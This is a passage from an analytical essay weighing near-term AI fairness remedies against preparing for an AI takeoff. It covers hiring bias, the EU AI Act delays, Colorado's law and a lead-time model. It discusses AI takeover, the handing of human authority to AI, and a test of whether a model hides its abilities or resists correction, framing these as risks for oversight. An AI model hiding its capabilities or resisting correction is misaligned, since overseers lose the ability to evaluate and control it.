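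So the hiring problem can wait only if the means of correcting it survive. Unfair hiring would probably be much easier to fix after a takeoff that left courts and elections intact. But if a takeoff put a few people beyond the reach of the law, rejected applicants would have nobody to appeal to, and the statistician's audits would be of little use. Some near-term fairness work is therefore more urgent than the rest, which arguments over "present" and "future" harms tend to miss. An audit of one model may be out of date before a takeoff begins. A legal right to see the records, or to have a person review an automated decision, is more urgent because people could use it on later systems too.

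### Would a superintelligence correct injustice by itself?

The case for waiting is strongest if superintelligence would be both clever and just. It might see through prejudices that people take for granted, as people now see through those of earlier centuries. It would also make generosity easier. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today, so owners who kept 99% could still end poverty. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that countries with rising incomes tend to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic.

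The opposing claim is that a superintelligence would serve whoever directs it. This looks more likely by default, because "aligned" usually means that an AI does what its developers or users intend, and their intentions may be unjust. Such an AI would help a politician cling to power as ably as it would help a doctor find a cure. A company could instead train it to refuse selfish requests or to challenge its users' opinions, but then someone at the company would have to decide before the transition which requests are selfish.

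Good advice is also easy to ignore. Government officials can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for loyalty or personal ties.

Neither claim is certain, but the evidence favours the second. Developers can make AI follow instructions, though imperfectly, while nobody has shown that greater intelligence brings a sense of justice. Owners of AI could relieve material poverty at little cost to themselves, which is a serious reason to let that problem wait. It is a much weaker reason to wait on political exclusion, because people who live on an owner's generosity can lose everything when the owner changes his mind. Even if a superintelligence would correct every injustice when asked, people would need access to it in order to ask, and early work can change who has that access.

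### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let AI decide for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. As in the argument for self-driving cars, they think that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to insist on a human decision. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

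Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei thought that even some tasks might need limits, such as building new AI systems without enough human supervision. Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

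Amodei's rivals took much the same position on government. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman called the idea terrible. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. His criticism has merit, since all of these companies sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, but it applies to Anthropic too.

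Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, opposes a handover but does not think this agreement makes one unlikely. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that many people in the industry think AI will inevitably take charge, whether or not they think that would be good. If he is right, a handover could happen without anyone having chosen it.

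The line between handing over a task and handing over government is also hard to maintain in practice. An office that decides who gets disability benefits might start by having an AI draft decisions for a civil servant to sign. If the drafts are good, the office might let the AI decide the simple cases, then all of them, and finally the appeals. Each step only automates a task, and makes the service faster and perhaps fairer. But after ten years, the staff who knew the rules might have left, and nobody could tell whether the AI still applied them properly. The office could switch it off, but it would need years to train replacements. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears this on a larger scale, with people no longer able to understand the systems that run finance and politics.

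Some people would deliberately hand control to an AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure of such an AI's benevolence, and asks when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. The objection about consent holds even if the AI is perfectly good. It is also a reason to wait, because people can agree to a handover later but may be unable to reverse one.

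Voting rights for AI would raise the same difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the possibility that some AI systems will deserve political representation, but warn that giving each copy a vote would give the most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. If a law granting those votes turned out to be a mistake, people would need the copies' votes to repeal it.

By the first test, legislatures should wait to grant AI broad authority but should set the rules for granting it now. A legislature could allow AI to make a class of decisions for two years at a time, require the office concerned to keep enough trained staff to take the work back, and have those staff do the work for a few weeks each year to prove that they can. This would cost money and sometimes lead to worse decisions. Where AI is clearly safer, as it may be with driving, more people would die, and a legislature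 might reasonably accept a much looser rule. It has no such excuse for haste with armies, courts or elections, where the people who lost control would also lose the means of getting it back.

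## How to divide attention when the time left is uncertain

Keeping trained staff ready to take decisions back from an AI costs money that a government could spend on checking the hiring software employers use today. Public concern about a takeoff seems to take little or nothing away from concern about present harms, but money and officials' time must be divided between them.

### Whether worry about one danger crowds out the other

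Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about the harm AI does now. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

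Three of the four groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how serious its impact would be.

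The table compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and "significant" here means significant after correcting for testing that many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First result | Result in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 in Study 1, significant | +0.25, significant |
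| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The 0.42 fall in concern is the only result that supports the idea that catastrophe distracts people, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall in concern but not one of 0.42. However, Study 3 differed from Study 2 in that it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every danger in a category instead of just one.

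Participants in all four groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a frightening article doesn't make readers forget about biased software, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of frightening coverage, since nobody in the experiments read more than five headlines. Hoes worded her conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

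People can worry about two things at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Settling the matter would require following particular budgets and committee calendars over several years, and the answer would probably differ from one budget to another. A donor who gives to prevent human extinction might never have paid for hiring audits, whereas a regulator who moves two staff members to a new problem has two fewer for the old one.

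Concern about present harms might even help people who worry about a takeoff. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. People who say they are concerned may not go on to vote or give money. But if the result holds, a campaigner who wants a law on dangerous AI has a practical reason to talk about employment too.

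### How long fairness remedies take

If takeoff comes soon, the amount of fairness work wasted will depend on lead time, the years between starting work on a problem and the first benefit to the people affected. Lead times vary widely.

One of the quickest fixes followed an audit called Gender Shades, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, then named the companies and published their error rates. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini) found that within seven months, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii had all released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still made far more mistakes on other people's faces than on white men's. Five companies are too few to prove that naming them publicly made a difference, but the results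 suggest it did.

A case over Facebook's housing advertisements took much longer. The American housing department began its action in 2018, according to Search Engine Land's *HUD settlement changes the way Meta delivers housing ads*. It alleged that Facebook discriminated in how it targeted and delivered the advertisements. The Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, on 21 June 2022, and a court approved their settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the housing law then allowed, and agreed to build a new delivery system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

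By January 2023 the system existed, and the Justice Department and Meta had agreed on targets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to compare the people eligible to see each advertisement with the people who actually saw it. By the end of 2023, the difference between the two audiences had to be 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the covered advertisements, and by estimated race for 81.0%. An outside reviewer checked the figures, and the agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

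It is unclear whether the settlement helped many people find homes. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in its terms. The targets are based on total views of an advertisement, so showing it repeatedly to the same person counts as progress. Meta could also close a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, and it could apply the new system only to small advertisers. Five years of work had changed the product, but much remained to be done to make the housing market fairer.

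The case against Workday has not got that far. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, first sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The ruling that only let the claims go ahead came three years later (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

Laws that cover a whole industry can take longer still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, including recruitment software, were supposed to start on 2 August 2026, but companies needed technical standards to know how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its staff updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in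 April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

So the EU postponed the deadlines, and the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval in June 2026. According to the Council's statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, stand-alone systems such as recruitment software now have until 2 December 2027, and systems inside products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and complains that the EU has only gained time.

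The same amendment also shows that a legislature can move fast when a rule is simple. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission first proposed the amendment. Companies don't need a technical standard to understand the ban.

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. It was last scheduled to start on 30 June 2026. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The old law required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one mostly requires them to tell people what the software did. The new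 requirements start on 1 January 2027.

Even that date was contested in the autumn, while the state's attorney general was still drafting the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months after the final rules appear. He noted that the attorney general's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

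| Remedy | Official or public start | First benefit | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of face-analysis software | 2017 | New versions by August 2018 | About a year |
| EU ban on AI-made sexual images without consent | November 2025 | 2 December 2026 | About a year |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | 2024 | Due 1 January 2027 | Over two and a half years |
| Lawsuit against Workday | 2023 | No ruling on discrimination by June 2026 | Over three years |
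| Meta's housing advertisements | 2018 | New system in January 2023 | Four to five years |
| EU duties for recruitment software | 2021 | Due 2 December 2027 | Over six years |

These figures slightly understate how long remedies take, because researchers and journalists had usually spent years documenting the problem before the official start. They also leave out cases where no remedy came.

Nobody involved in the European or Colorado delays gave superintelligence as a reason for postponing protection against unfair hiring. The reasons in Europe were missing standards, unfinished arrangements in member states and a wish to make the economy more competitive. Colorado's delay followed a lawsuit. Legislators might have resisted the delays harder if they had spent less time on other AI issues, and two cases can't rule that out. But the other issue in the Colorado attorney general's October rulemaking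 was chatbot safety, which also concerns a present harm.

### A simple model of lead times

The following model is an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Suppose a remedy takes L years to arrive and then does one unit of good each year until a transition in year T, which ends the benefit because it replaces the whole hiring system. If the transition comes first, the remedy does no good at all. The expected benefit is:

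**expected benefit = sum over all dates of: probability of T × (T − L, or zero if L is larger)**

Suppose the transition comes in 2, 8 or 25 years, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A one-year remedy then has an expected benefit of:

**0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.25 × 24 = 8.85 units**

and a five-year remedy of:

**0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 20 = 6.05 units**

The table adds a ten-year remedy, like the statistician's hiring project, and two other sets of odds.

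| Odds of a transition in 2, 8 and 25 years | One-year remedy | Five-year remedy | Ten-year remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 8.85 | 6.05 | 3.75 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 15%, 35%, 50% | 14.6 | 11.05 | 7.5 |

The last row is for someone who thinks only a hard takeoff would wipe out the benefits. The chance of a hard takeoff by the end of 2028 is perhaps 10–24%, well below the chance of automated research by then. In a gradual transition, courts and employers could adapt the remedy as they went, so the first row is probably too pessimistic for anyone who expects automation soon but a takeoff lasting years.

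Moving from the first row to the second reduces the value of the one-year remedy by 49%, the five-year remedy by 57% and the ten-year remedy by 60%. Shorter timelines therefore make all fairness work less valuable, especially slow work. But much of the value comes from the least likely date. In the first row, the five-year remedy gets 5 of its 6.05 units from the 25-year case. Even for someone who thinks a transition within eight years is 90% likely, most of the five-year remedy's value comes from the other 10%. Writing off slow remedies therefore requires being nearly certain that a takeoff will happen soon.

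Lead time also matters less than how much good a remedy does each year. To match the one-year remedy, the five-year remedy has to do 1.46 times as much good per year in the first row and 1.73 times as much in the second. Real remedies differ by far more than that. An audit might improve the software of three companies, whereas a law might cover every employer in the European Union. If the law works, it could easily be the better choice despite the wait.

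#### Benefits that last, and benefits that wear off

So far the transition ends everything. Some remedies might survive it, such as a legal right to have a person review an automated rejection. Let S be the further good that a remedy does after the transition, provided that it was in place beforehand. The five-year remedy is in place in time for the transitions in years 8 and 25, which together have a 60% chance in the first row and 30% in the second. Its expected benefit becomes:

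**6.05 + 0.60 × S in the first row, and 2.6 + 0.30 × S in the second**

Suppose the right would do one unit of good a year for 20 years after the transition, but only if courts still work, and there is a 25% chance that they will. S is then 5. In the first row, the five-year remedy rises to 9.05 units and overtakes the one-year remedy's 8.85. In the second, it rises to 4.1, still below the one-year remedy's 4.5. With a 50% chance that courts survive, the five-year remedy does more good in both rows, by 12.05 to 8.85 and by 5.6 to 4.5. The two remedies break even when that chance is about 23% in the first row and 32% in the second.

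This reversal depends on the quick remedy no longer working after the transition, as would be the case for an audit of one model. If both remedies lasted equally well afterwards, the quick one would still be the better choice, because it is certain to be ready in time.

The quick remedy may stop working before the transition. The model assumes that one year of auditing helps for up to 24 years, but the racial gap in OpenAI's models changed direction within fourteen months. If an audit helps for only two years, its expected benefit falls from 8.85 to 1.6 units in the first row and from 4.5 to 1.3 in the second. The five-year remedy then has the higher expected benefit in both rows, even if S is zero. The statistician could repeat the audit every two years, but the remedy would then take up a good part of her working life instead of one year.

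#### Splitting the work up, or waiting

A long project has a higher expected benefit if it delivers some of that benefit early. Suppose the statistician divides her ten-year project so that each year's work immediately delivers a tenth of the benefit, perhaps by getting software fixed one industry at a time. For the same amount of work, her expected benefit rises from 3.75 to about 5.9 units in the first row, and from 1.5 to about 2.6 in the second. Some projects can't be divided this way, such as a court case, which compensates nobody until it is finished.

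She could also wait two years to see whether the transition comes before she starts anything slow. In the first row, waiting lowers the value of the five-year remedy from 6.05 to 4.85 units, but it saves her two years of wasted effort in the 40% of cases where the transition arrives in year two. Waiting might be sensible if she would spend those years preparing for a takeoff or working on a quick remedy, but if she would spend them reading forecasts, she should start now.

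The EU's delay causes a similar loss. Adding sixteen months to a five-year remedy takes away 0.8 units in the first row. Officials who postpone a rule because compliance is expensive should count that loss too.

She can't use the model to choose between the two job offers. She would first have to estimate how much good her preparation for a takeoff would do, in the same units as the good done by a year of fairer hiring, and no survey or court record contains that number.

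### Fairness work that holds up either way

The work that looks best across all three rows produces benefits within about a year, creates something people can use on software that hasn't been built yet, or, ideally, does both.

Reusable tests rank highest on that measure. A report on the bias in one model goes out of date when the employer changes models. The statistician could instead build a program that generates matched pairs of applicants, sends them to any hiring tool and compares the answers. Someone else could then run it on next year's tools with little effort. She could have a first version working within a year. The Gender Shades follow-up suggests that she should also publish the results under the companies' names.

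The EU amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems also widened the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The wider grounds are already in force, so auditors can use them for more than a year before the postponed duties begin.

General legal rights take longer to win but need less revision afterwards. Colorado's new law covers any technology that uses personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance or health care, among other things. That definition doesn't depend on how the software works, so the law would apply to a model from 2030 as well as to one from 2026. If such a tool helps reject an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation, correct wrong information and request a review by a person.

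The law's weak point is enforcement. It gives people no new right to sue, so it relies mainly on the attorney general, who until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. That delay is minor in ordinary times, but it could be half the transition in a hard takeoff, when a single state office would have many other emergencies. A right that applicants could enforce themselves would be more reliable.

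California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, are narrower because they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can avoid them by having someone who understands the software's output, checks it and has the authority to overrule it. As AI improves and employers stop checking, more decisions will come under the rules without new legislation. The rules are stronger when they do apply, because a business must then offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. A tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do a job is exempt from this requirement if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer who wants to use that exception has a reason to pay for the statistician's test.

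Keeping records is cheap and easy to overlook. Colorado requires developers and employers to keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance. Those records may not include the applications. Regulators should require companies to keep the applications too, because courts would need them to compensate wrongly rejected people later.

Other fairness work depends more on long timelines. Technical standards for one type of software may be obsolete before anyone applies them. A settlement like Meta's, which sets numerical targets for one company's advertising system, doesn't apply to other systems. A five-year study of how one hiring tool affects careers could teach us a lot, but only if employers are still using something similar when it ends. Such work can still be worthwhile, but its supporters should be able to explain why they expect to have enough time for it.

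### Proposals for working together

Researchers had been trying to bring the two sides together for several years before these laws. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the effects of AI at Cambridge, argued that splitting the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because their problems are connected. Rules that a country adopts for today's systems become precedents for later ones. Methods for checking whether one system is reliable may also be useful for many others.

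In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the labels and suggested replacing them with four questions: how advanced the AI is, how long its effects will last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Two researchers who think of themselves as opponents may find that they disagree about only one of these. The statistician and a colleague who works on AI control might both care about lasting effects and expect advanced systems, but differ on how much certainty they need before acting, which is much easier to discuss than whose problem is real.

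In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more practical approach. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's notion of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two people may want employers to keep trained staff who can overrule software, one because applicants deserve a fair hearing and the other because society should be able to switch AI off. They can support the same clause in a bill without first settling their disagreement about takeoff.

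Several measures in this debate fit that description. Both sides can use outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, reports of serious incidents, and protection for employees who speak up. Both also need regulators with technical staff, who are hard to hire and take years to train. A shortage of such people is probably a bigger obstacle than the disagreement about dates, and money spent on training them is useful in every row of the table.

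When people support the same measure for different reasons, those reasons matter once somebody has to write the details, such as which systems the law covers. Colorado's law covers tools that affect decisions about individual people. It would not cover a model that an AI company uses only for its own research, which is the kind of system that most worries people concerned about a takeoff. A law that covered only the largest models would leave out the small, cheap programs that screen many job applications. A bill could cover both, but it would be longer, have more opponents and need two kinds of inspector.

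Preventing discrimination and keeping AI under control can also compete for time. Suppose a regulator has fourteen days to test a new model before its developer may use it. Checking for discrimination means running thousands of matched applications, which a computer can do overnight. Checking whether the model hides its abilities or would resist correction takes skilled people most of the two weeks, and may still give no clear answer. The two aims hardly compete in this case, because the discrimination test takes so little time that it would be foolish to leave it out. They compete much more if the regulator also has to investigate how employers use the model, since that takes many months of interviews and document review.

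The trade-off is hardest to avoid in individual careers. A country can put some statisticians on hiring software and others on AI control, and it would be reckless to put all of them on either, but one statistician has only one working life. Her best choice depends on the forecasts, what she is unusually good at, and how many others are already doing each job. If she is one of a handful of people who can test hiring tools well, leaving that work would do applicants a lot of harm, even if a takeoff is fairly likely. If dozens of others could replace her there and almost nobody is preparing her state's government for a takeoff, helping the government prepare looks better, even to someone who doubts that a takeoff is coming soon.
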